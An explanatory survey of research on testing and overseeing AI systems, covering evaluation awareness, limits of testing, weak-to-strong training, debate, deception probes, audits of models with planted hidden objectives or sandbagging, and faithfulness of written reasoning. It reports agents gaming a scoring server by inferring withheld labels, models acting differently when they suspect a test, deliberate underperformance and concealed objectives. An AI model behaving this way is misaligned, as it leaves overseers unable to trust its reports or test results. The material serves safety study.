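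The latest system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, mostly show that models are increasingly aware of being tested. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript from a behavioural audit. A judge then scored how much awareness of being tested seemed to shape the model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached the threshold, which requires a link between that awareness and a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

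Frequent remarks by a model about being tested can prevent an assessment altogether. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to assess a leading model's alignment for this reason.

### Whether awareness changes behaviour

A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would in ordinary use. cheema complains that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how much awareness of being tested improves or worsens the model's behaviour.

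To find out whether awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour, Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with it in Claude Opus 4.6. The system card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, describes modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, especially cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, but limited effects elsewhere. Tests may therefore make the model look somewhat safer than it is. Alternatively, wondering whether a request is a test may help the model recognise misuse. If so, it would also recognise misuse by real users, and the test results would be accurate.

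Results from other models are also mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic suppressed stated awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios designed to tempt it. Donnelly and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which adding or removing reasoning about tests changed how often models acted covertly, but also a 2026 study of open models in which the same kind of change had at most a small effect on the answers.

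The effect may depend on the model version. According to peralice, telling the model that its environment was part of a benchmark sharply reduced cheating by Fable 5.2, but cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This comparison covers only one environment, and an explicit statement may have a stronger effect than a suspicion the model forms by itself.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. They tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with those from similar situations in anonymised records of real programming work. The models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2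 and 37.4 percentage points.

The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of this. Models that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. Those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material succeeded 22.8% of the time, perhaps because they mistook the warnings for an attack. The researchers caution that the test cases and the real ones matched only approximately.

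A test can therefore make a system's behaviour look better or worse than it is in real use, so developers can't correct the result by assuming that real behaviour is always worse. They also can't rely on a test staying realistic. OpenAI warns that newer models detect artificial data and inconsistent responses from simulated tools that earlier models did not, even in tests built from real conversations.

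### Rare failures

Tests may miss rare failures even if a system can't distinguish tests from use. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.03%. A higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 0.03%.

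At a million uses a day, a failure rate of 0.03% means 300 failures a day. The real number may be much lower, but the tests alone can't rule out 300. The upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so developers would need about three million trials without a failure to lower the bound to one failure a day.

The calculation assumes that each trial is a separate random draw from the cases that occur in real use. Developers often create many tests by varying a few templates. If they made the 10,000 payroll tests from 100 shift patterns by changing only the employees' names, they may in effect have run 100 trials. The bound would then be about 3%, or 30,000 failures a day.

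Failures can also share a cause that was absent during testing. If the payroll program goes wrong only on the night the clocks go back, 10,000 tests in June will all pass, and then every night worker's payslip may be wrong. An average of 300 failures a day over a year could consist of about 110,000 failures on one night and none on the others. People who look for ways to make a system fail also violate the assumption, because they repeat whatever makes it fail.

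A signal that distinguishes tests from actual use can make the upper bound on the failure rate worthless. In Santos-Grueiro's simulation, the robot that relied on guardrails failed about eight times in 100,000 test episodes. The standard calculation puts the upper bound on its failure rate at 0.014%, but its failure rate in use was more than 3,000 times higher.

### The case for expecting good generalisation

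None of these results shows that a system with a good test record is likely to behave badly elsewhere. Machine learning is useful because trained systems usually do well on examples they haven't seen. Many rules fit any set of training examples, and training often finds one that also works well on new cases. "Pay people correctly" seems simpler than "pay people correctly unless nobody is checking", so a developer who has rewarded correct pay in many different situations might reasonably expect the system to have learned the first rule.

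Earlier evidence partly supports this view. Rolnick and colleagues trained networks on mostly random labels, and the networks still learned to recognise digits, although memorising the wrong labels would have fitted the training data better. The models in OpenAI's study respected warnings more often in real work than in the test. Santos-Grueiro's own model learned to switch between behaviours only after it was trained on both, and it almost never switched when he changed the wording.

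Santos-Grueiro replies that his model easily learned the extra condition through standard training, so a preference for simplicity doesn't reliably rule out such behaviour. That is a fair answer to the objection that a conditional rule is too complicated for a model to learn. It is weaker evidence about ordinary training, in which developers don't provide examples of bad behaviour when the signal is absent.

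More seriously, an unintended goal may be as simple as the intended one. In goal misgeneralisation, a system remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its developers did not mean to teach. The best-known example is an agent trained to play the video game CoinRun, where it had to reach a coin that was always at the far right of the level in training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. Going right had earned the same rewards as getting the coin and was probably easier to learn. This failure did not require the agent to be able to recognise a test, and every reward it had received was correct.

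Moving the coin in some of the training levels makes this mistake less common, because the two goals then earn different rewards. Developers can do the same for the payroll agent by including depots with unusual records, nights when the clocks change and repairs that pass the usual checks but leave someone underpaid. Good behaviour across such cases is much better evidence that the agent favours correct pay than the same number of passes on ordinary repairs. However, it can distinguish that goal only from the alternatives the developers thought to test for.

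## Judging work beyond the overseer's ability

Developers can add the small depot to a test because somebody can work out what its staff should earn. They also want AI systems to do work that nobody can check so thoroughly, such as writing a million lines of complicated code or designing an experiment to find out whether another model is honest. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that help people or weaker models judge such work.

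### Withholding the answer from the overseer

If nobody can judge a task, researchers can't tell whether an oversight method has reached the right verdict on it. They therefore test these methods on tasks that are too hard for the overseer but not for the experimenter:

1. The experimenter chooses tasks with known answers.
2. A weaker overseer, either a person or a model, has to judge work on these tasks without seeing the answers.
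3. The overseer gets help from a stronger model, or the stronger model trains on the overseer's labels.
4. The experimenter scores the result against the held-back answers and compares it with what happens without the method.

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do, and experts supply answers that the non-experts don't see.

The results carry over to tasks that nobody can answer only if the weak overseer's mistakes resemble the ones people would make on them. The stronger model must also have the relevant knowledge in a form that is just as easy to draw out, and it must behave the same way when no answer key exists. Finally, the researchers must not have adjusted their method until it matched the held-back answers, since they couldn't do that on a task with no known answers.

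### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model in place of the human overseer. Their models, from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, are long out of date, but researchers still use their measure. They trained a weak model on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a strong model on the weak model's labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the strong model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is:

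PGR = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (ceiling − weak model)

If the weak model is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80% and the strong model reaches 75% with the weak labels, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A PGR of 0 means that the strong model does no better than the weak model, and a PGR of 1 means that the weak model's mistakes did not lower the strong model's accuracy.

Most of a weak model's mistakes fall on particular kinds of example, so a strong model trained on its labels could learn to copy them. Burns and colleagues hoped for a better result because a strong model has already learned much from ordinary text, and the labels may only need to show it which task people want done.

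With a teacher at about the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. Adding a loss term that encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. But GPT-4 recovered little of the gap when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is the job of a reward model in RLHF. No method worked in every setting. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably work poorly for models more capable than people unless researchers improved it.

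*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes from a mathematical analysis that the weak model must generalise well and be well calibrated, and that training the strong model too much on the weak model's labels leads it to overfit to them.

Burns and colleagues point out two ways their experiment may be too easy. Their strong models had probably learned little about the mistakes small models make, whereas a future model will have learned a lot about human mistakes and may imitate them more easily. Their models were also trained on plenty of text by people who could do the tasks. A model that surpasses people won't have been trained on examples of work at its own level, so its knowledge may be harder to draw out. They also checked their methods against the correct answers many times during development, although they held out the largest model and about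 half the language tasks.

### Automated research on the same measure

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to AI agents. A model with 0.5 billion parameters had to teach one with 4 billion to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97. The agents could not see the correct labels, but they could submit predictions to a server that returned their PGR.

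One of the agents' methods estimates how reliable each weak label is and combines it with the strong model's prediction. Suppose the strong model gives answer A a 70% chance of being better, but the weak teacher, which is right in about 60% of such cases, chooses B. A then has a weight of 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 and B has a weight of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, so A is now 61% likely to be better. The strong model trains on that estimate instead of the teacher's label, and the method then repeats the calculation with the trained model's predictions. The method reached a PGR of 0.78.

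The researchers tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production data and infrastructure. The gain was only half a point, which was within the noise. The model's preferences between answers were too weak to correct the labels. In the example, if the strong model had given A only a 51% chance, the combined estimate would still have favoured the teacher's choice, B, by 59% to 41%. The researchers suspect that their way of asking the model for its preferences was too simple. They did not try the agents' best method at this scale.

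They also applied two of the agents' methods to other datasets. The best one worked for judging both mathematics and code. The other worked for mathematics but failed on code, where it relied on judgments that the strong model was worse at making.

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. They exploited accidental patterns in the data, kept the luckiest of many training runs and worked out some of the withheld labels from changes in the score. Limiting submissions prevented this only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of work. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

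The agents received so many scores that the held-back answers served as validation data, so the transfer to mathematics and code is better evidence than the score of 0.97. If nobody can judge a task, no server can return a PGR for it. Agents would have to develop a method on tasks with known answers and hope that it carried over, which it failed to do in the Sonnet 4 trial.

### Labels that only have to agree with each other

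Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, dispensed with the teacher. Their method starts from a model that has learned only to predict text, and has that model label its own training examples:

1. The method gives a few examples, such as eight, random labels.
2. It picks another example and gives it the label that the model considers most likely in light of all the others. It can also revisit an earlier label.
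3. It resolves contradictions. Two solutions to the same mathematical problem can't both be right if their final answers differ, for instance.
4. It keeps the change if a total score rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but does so less often as the search goes on.

The score is α × (the sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (the number of contradictions), where α is a weight the researchers choose. Once the labels are complete, the model trains on them.

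This worked as well as training on correct labels when tested on mathematical solutions and common misconceptions. It also did better than training on human labels at judging which of two answers was more helpful and harmless, although the "correct" labels in that test were the majority verdicts of four people.

The most informative test was to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. People were right 60% of the time, while the trained model was right 80% of the time, as often as when it was trained on correct labels. The held-back answers came from what the bloggers had reported about themselves, so the experimenters didn't need a judge better than the model.

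Anthropic's researchers then trained a reward model without human labels. It scored 75.0% on a standard benchmark, compared with 72.2% for one trained on human labels. An assistant trained with the new reward model won 60% of comparisons against one trained with the reward model that used human labels, but another of Anthropic's reward models judged these comparisons, and its mistakes may have influenced the result.

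Labels can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. Suppose a model labels 100 payroll repairs according to whether they really work, and can predict each label from the others with 80% confidence. The sum of the log probabilities is 100 × log 0.8, or −22.3. If it instead labels them according to whether they would look sound to a reviewer, it might predict each label with 95% confidence, for a sum of −5.1. Neither set contains a contradiction, so the method selects the second. It can select false labels whenever they are consistent and easier for the model to predict than the true ones.

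Earlier methods relied on logical consistency, and Wen, Ankner and colleagues cite the related objection that many prominent features of a text satisfy the same consistency rules as truth. They added mutual predictability to address this, which helps when the concept people want is the one most natural to the model. In a test where the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the task pointed to that preference. They accept that people would still have to check whether the model had understood a concept as intended.

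Another experiment compared the method's labels with equally accurate labels whose mistakes were random. Models did better with the method's labels, perhaps because those labels fitted the models' own understanding of the task. If so, the mistakes in the method's labels may also fit that understanding, which would make them hard for the same model to notice.

### Training on easy cases

Developers could also train only on cases the overseer can judge reliably, and hope the system does equally well on harder ones. Burns and colleagues call this easy-to-hard generalisation. The payroll company might train its agent on repairs to a single calculation, which an expert can trace from start to finish, before asking it to replace the whole program.

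The code dataset that Wen, Qiu and colleagues used includes a test of this kind. The models learned to judge solutions to easy and medium programming problems, and the researchers tested them on harder ones, up to "very hard". They included equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions at every level so that a model couldn't score well just by learning that most solutions to hard problems are wrong. The test doesn't isolate easy-to-hard generalisation, though, because the strong model learned from a weak teacher's labels instead of reliable ones.

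Training only on easy cases keeps the overseer's mistakes out of the data, but it can't show what the system should do when the overseer would be mistaken. In the diamond example, a reporter that tells the truth and one that predicts what a person would believe give the same answers on every easy case.

Some people expect training on a wider range of checkable tasks to improve performance on uncheckable ones. They can cite writing, which models now do well even though no program can score it. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can judge writing fairly reliably, so models have had good feedback on it. They see more difficulty with tasks such as designing an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. A developer could train a system to predict the results of existing honesty tests, since predictions are easy to score, but the system may learn little about honesty if those tests measure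 it poorly.

### Debate

In a debate, two AI models argue before a weaker judge about whether an answer is right. The judge may be able to recognise a flaw it couldn't have found on its own. Suppose one model claims that the payroll repair is sound, and the other replies that a shift from 22:00 to 06:00 at the small depot comes out as zero hours. A judge who has never heard of the depot can check this by running that one shift.

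Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a form of debate in which a proposer solves a problem and defends its solution, while a critic decides whether to agree. The judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, then labels the solution correct or incorrect. In consultancy, the comparison condition, the judge hears only the proposer. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning. Hidden tests and hidden solutions determined whether each proposed solution was actually correct.

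The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often judges that reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checked the solution, consultancy → debate |
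|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge kept checking for itself. In the two critic-judge pairs that did not benefit, the critic was about as accurate as the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's argument instead of testing it. Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right solutions they rejected stayed about the same. This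 matters for training because accepting a wrong solution rewards the mistake.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Later rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a developer could get most of the gain from a single independent critique. Simpler wording in the judge's instructions reduced the gain for the first pair in the table from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

In earlier experiments, as Elasky and colleagues describe them, debate helped most when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, and helped less when the judge could see everything. The new results show that debate can improve judgement without hidden evidence, but five pairs of models are too few to establish when it will. The researchers also didn't train any debaters on the judges' verdicts. Such training might produce more persuasive critics as well as more accurate ones.

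Elasky and colleagues recommend checking that the critic beats the judge before relying on debate. That check requires known correct answers, so on a task without them, a developer would have to assume that the critic's advantage on similar tasks carries over.

### As the gap between overseer and system grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how an overseer's chance of winning against an opponent changes with the abilities of both. They used Elo ratings, which are used in chess to predict a result from the difference between two players' ratings. An overseer rated D points below its opponent wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)), so one rated 400 points below has a 1 in 11 chance of winning.

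They also modelled a plan in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one. In one example, the final system is 500 points above the first overseer in general ability and has a 300-point advantage over it in the oversight game. Each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game for both sides.

- With one step, the overseer wins 15% of the time.
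- With two steps, the opponent's advantage is only 50 points at each. The overseer wins each step 43% of the time and both 18% of the time.
- With three steps, the overseer has a 33-point advantage at each and wins 55% of the time, but it wins all three only 16% of the time.

Smaller steps are easier, but a plan with more steps has more chances to fail. Engels and colleagues applied this model to four games, using ratings from contests between language models. The success rates below are for a final system whose general capability is 400 points higher than the first overseer's.

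| Game | Overseer's task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which side is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group through discussion | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a deliberate flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate did best partly because more capable models were better judges but not more successful debaters. This pattern came from questions about common misconceptions. Two other question sets gave similar results, but on a fourth, more capable judges did hardly any better. The 51.7% is less impressive than it looks in the table, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right in half of all single debates.

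Engels and colleagues found signs that some of their games may not resemble real oversight. More capable models won the code game more often because they were better at writing flaws that worked, not at hiding them, and many of the flaws would have been obvious to a person. The researchers also assume that the two sides in a debate oppose each other, but warn that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

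### What the debaters know and the judge doesn't

"AI Safety via Debate", the 2018 paper that made the original theoretical case for debate, treats the AI's advantage over the judge as the ability to do more computation. Finding a timetable without clashes for a large school may take impossibly long, for example, but anyone can check a finished one. Debate extends this kind of checking to arguments too long for the judge to check in full, because the debaters narrow their disagreement to a single step that the judge can check.

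In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) think an AI's advantage over its overseer is likely to lie at least as much in facts it has learned about the world as in computing power. Even a superhuman computer probably can't solve the hardest cases of some computational problems. When a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, appears to solve such a problem, it has probably learned which cases occur in nature.

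If they are right, a critic may sometimes have no short, checkable evidence to show the judge. It can show that a particular shift comes out as zero hours. But if it has learned from millions of programs that a certain design tends to fail after a few years, the judge may have to accept that claim without being able to check it.

Earlier theory mostly assumes that debaters already know which arguments the judge will accept. Lechner and colleagues propose a model in which debaters have to learn this from the judge's verdicts, without ever seeing the correct answers. They prove that on some problems, opposing debaters cannot learn to answer correctly, while cooperating debaters can do so after a fixed number of mistakes.

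It also proves that wrong verdicts can lead debaters to make many more mistakes. On some problems that debaters could learn with d mistakes under a perfect judge, a judge who gets k rounds wrong will cause a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. If d is 20 and the judge errs in 1% of rounds, the debaters could be wrong in about 20% of rounds, depending on the constant of proportionality. In ordinary learning from labels, the long-run error rate would be close to 1%.

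These are worst cases, and the proofs don't show that real debates resemble them. The result about cooperation would also be hard to act on. In the model, cooperating debaters share the aim of giving correct answers, but a judge who sees only their arguments may not be able to tell them from the debaters Engels and colleagues worry about.

### Dividing a task into parts

Several other proposals divide a difficult task into parts that people can judge separately, then combine the verdicts. Bowkis and colleagues object that some parts will still be hard to judge. To assess whether a new AI system is safe, for example, someone has to decide how much weight to give an experiment on a different model, and experts may disagree. The uncertainties in the parts may also be related, which would make the verdicts hard to combine.

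Bowkis and colleagues accept that dividing work is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole. The parts may need to be much easier, though. Suppose reviewers judge whole repairs correctly 70% of the time. They then divide each repair into five parts, make independent mistakes on them, and reach the right overall verdict only if they judge all five correctly. With 90% accuracy on each part, they would judge about 59% of repairs correctly. They would need more than 93% accuracy on each part to improve on 70%.

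Debate avoids some of this multiplication, because the judge rules only on the part the debaters dispute. A judge who is right about 90% of disputed parts could be right about 90% of repairs, if the critic always disputes the part that matters.

### From answerable questions to unanswerable ones

Bowkis and colleagues raise an objection that applies to every experiment with held-back answers. If nobody can score the true task, there is no direct way to measure whether success on an easier task carries over to it. The methods have already had trouble with smaller changes. One of the automated researchers' ideas failed when the task changed from mathematics to code, and another produced no improvement at production scale.

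Held-back answers can still rule out methods. If a judge accepts false arguments about programs that have tests, a developer has little reason to trust it with programs that don't. Researchers can also widen the gap between overseer and system in stages, as Engels and colleagues did, to see whether a method's accuracy declines steadily or collapses. A steady decline gives some basis for predicting accuracy at the next stage, although accuracy could still collapse just beyond the last stage they could test.

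Another reply is to use questions that no person can judge but whose answers are available from another source, like the bloggers' descriptions of themselves. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research projects that finished after a model's training data ends. The overseer and the model could assess a project from its early notes, and the experimenter could then compare their assessment with what the project found. This resembles the real problem, because the experts who started the project didn't know the answer either.

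A debater that would otherwise mislead its judge might argue honestly whenever it inferred that someone probably had the answer. Recent research results are a better test than old exam questions because the debater can't recall whether anyone has settled the question. But it may still infer that someone has the answer, since people rarely ask for predictions of results they can't check.

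## Planted flaws and evidence from inside the system

A debater that argues honestly only when it expects someone to check the answer may never reveal this through its arguments alone. Developers may learn more from inside the system, as Santos-Grueiro proposes. They can record a model's internal calculations or read the reasoning that many current models write before they answer. Either might show which of two objectives is behind behaviour that both would produce, but only if developers can tell that they have interpreted the evidence correctly.

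### Probes

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers. Developers collect statements they know to be true and others they know to be false, record the activations for each, and look for a pattern that separates the two groups. A simple method is to average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other. According to *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026), Marks and Tegmark showed in 2023 that such probes, trained on one factual subject, can also work on another.

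Suppose two of the payroll agent's activations matter. The first is +1 if the agent represents its repair as working and −1 if it represents the repair as faulty. The second is +3 if the agent is about to report success and −3 if it is about to report failure. In honest reports the two always have the same sign, so the averages are (1, 3) for working repairs and (−1, −3) for faulty ones. The difference between these averages is (2, 6). The probe therefore multiplies the first activation by 2 and the second by 6, then adds the results. A positive total means "the repair works".

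If the developer also includes equal numbers of false reports, the averages become (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the probe's output does not depend on what the agent is about to report.

| Repair and report | Activations | Probe fitted on honest reports | Probe fitted on honest and false reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works, reports success | 1, 3 | 20 | 2 |
| Faulty, reports failure | −1, −3 | −20 | −2 |
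| Faulty, reports success | −1, 3 | 16 | −2 |
| Works, reports failure | 1, −3 | −16 | 2 |

The probe fitted on honest reports is right about every honest report and wrong about every false one, although the activations contain the correct answer each time. It resembles the reporter in the diamond example that predicts what a person would believe.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports the same pattern in real language models. It scores probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true case above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. Probes fitted only on cases where the model answered honestly scored close to 0 on cases where it answered falsely, while probes fitted on both kinds scored 1.000. A score near 0 means the probe ranks almost every pair backwards, so the information needed to tell true from false must still be there. The paper does not claim that other probes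 have failed for this reason.

### Where the labels come from

To fit the better probe, the developer needed false reports already identified as false. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that developers lack such examples for the most dangerous kind of deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. Labelling an example requires knowing what the system believes and wants, which is what the probe was supposed to reveal.

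The researchers give several reasons why apparent examples of deception may not be real ones. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have learned only that whining opens the door, and a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may have a similar reflex. Models also play roles, as in a widely used honesty benchmark where the model is a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its own rigid posture and racing pulse, as if it were writing a story. A prompt may also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it was very hard to persuade otherwise, so its claim to be Qwen may not have been a lie.

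Getting labels is less of a problem when developers can take them from easy cases. They can label "Paris is the capital of Italy" as false without judging an AI system's work. They can also create the state they want to detect, for example by instructing a model to lie, and vary the subject and style. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that probes with an AUROC above 0.96 on standard tests became unreliable when the style of the text changed. Training the probes on a wider range of styles raised their average AUROC to about 0.98 on styles not included in the training data.

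However, easy cases may differ from the ones that matter. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that detectors can do substantially worse on lies trained into a model than on lies requested in a prompt. The best probe also depends on the type of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that their best all-purpose probe improved AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type improved it by 0.108. To get the larger gain, a developer would have to know in advance which type to expect.

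Smith and colleagues accept that a probe trained on simple lies might also work on strategic deception. They object that nobody can currently test whether it does, and a developer would want evidence that the probe works before halting a release because of it.

When lies are rare, even a good probe can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a probe catches 95% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest reports. If 100 reports in a million are lies, it raises 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. So developers mostly use a probe that needs little compute to decide which cases a more compute-intensive classifier should examine.

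A probe also can't detect something that the system doesn't represent. If the agent has never come across the small depot, its report that everyone gets the right pay is false but not a lie. Even a perfect lie detector would not flag the report, and the depot's staff would still lose their hours.

### Audits of models with known flaws

Biologists use the term "model organism" for a species, such as the fruit fly, that they study to learn about others. In AI safety, it means a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a particular flaw. Because the researchers know what flaw they planted, it serves as a ground truth for scoring other people's attempts to find it.

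Marks, Treutlein and colleagues planted a flaw in a model for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They taught the model about errors that reward models make, trained it to exploit some of these errors, and then trained it to conceal that objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had access to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and did not find the objective.

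This suggests that access beyond ordinary conversation helps, although only one team lacked it. It is weaker evidence that reading activations helps, because the successful teams could also search the training data. The experiment also included no harmless models, so it couldn't show how often the teams would have judged one harmful.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to 56 models and 14 flaws, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or storing expected test results and presenting them as a full solution. They planted each flaw in two ways, training some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had behaved that way. They then trained every model not to confess its flaw, using two methods.

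An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each target model and made ten guesses about its flaw. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the best additional tool, which used another model to write many openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

Tools that read or changed activations helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and then on examples of how not to confess, but lowered it by about 4 percentage points on models whose training had also penalised confessions. One tool, which altered activations to make models more honest, led many of them to admit to flaws they didn't have. Another found activity related to the format of programming problems in a model that stored test results, but the investigator failed to guess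 the flaw.

These are detection rates without false-alarm rates. Every model had a flaw, and wrong guesses carried no penalty as long as one of the ten was right. An investigator who knew the list of 14 flaws and named ten at random would succeed 71% of the time without examining any model.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include harmless models. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbaggers. Each sandbagger did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password had to raise the model's score on at least one test by at least 10 percentage points, which confirmed that the model had the ability. The three harmless models had distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

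A second team spent 160 hours studying the models with transcripts, prompts and probes. It caught one sandbagger, missed the other and accused all three harmless models. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger across many tests, but they also responded to the distracting habits. Given another 80 hours and allowed to train the models, the team found the sandbagger it had missed. It still classified only two of the five models correctly, the same score it would have got by accusing all of them.

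Training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored each sandbagger's full performance, a more useful result for developers who only need to know what a model can do. The training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. The experiment used few models and one team of investigators, so Taylor and colleagues do not claim that their error rates apply more widely.

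### Whether planted flaws resemble unplanned ones

A planted flaw may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model narrowly on one behaviour changes a small and recognisable part of its activity, whereas a flaw that develops during ordinary training might be more spread out. A model trained to underperform unless given a password may also recover its ability more easily than one that underperforms because of a goal of its own.

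Planted flaws can also be unusually hard to find. A system that decided for itself to do badly might explain why in its written reasoning, but the sandbaggers had learned to underperform without needing to plan it, so investigators could not expect to find a plan there.

The way a flaw is planted strongly affects how often audits find it. In AuditBench, the average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest, although both types had the same 14 flaws. Nobody knows which type is more like a model whose flaws arose by accident, so a detection rate from a single type is a poor guide to what an audit of a new system would miss.

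Developers also have to check that they planted what they intended. Smith and colleagues note that training on invented documents only sometimes gives a model the intended belief. Developers can ask the model what it believes, but this stops working once the model has learned to hide the belief, so Smith and colleagues suggest planting beliefs that affect other behaviour. For example, a model trained to believe that its user is a woman may give different advice even if it refuses to say why.

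Real incidents don't rely on planted flaws, but investigators have to work out the cause themselves, as with the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Bowkis and colleagues' concern about combining related verdicts also applies here. If a developer has tested its probe, its auditors and its honesty test on the same planted flaws, all three could be wrong about a real flaw for the same reason.

### Written reasoning

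A model's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought, is easier to read than its activations. If the payroll agent writes that it will store the expected results because a general repair is too difficult, a reader can see the shortcut without using a probe. But a model may leave what determined its answer out of its written reasoning.

Researchers usually test for this by planting the cause. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the model answers a multiple-choice question, then receives it again with a line saying a Stanford professor favours a different option. If the model switches to that option, the line probably influenced it, and researchers can check whether its reasoning mentions that influence.

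The measured rate of omission depends heavily on the method used to check for it. *Lie to Me* (2026) applied two automated methods to the same reasoning. The reasoning acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time according to one method and 82.6% according to the other, which gives omission rates of about 30% and 17%. Most of the gap came from hints that appealed to the user's opinion or to the model's earlier answers. Models acknowledged hints far less often in their final answers than in their reasoning. The open model GPT-OSS-120B, for example, did so in 93.0% of its reasoning and in none of its answers.

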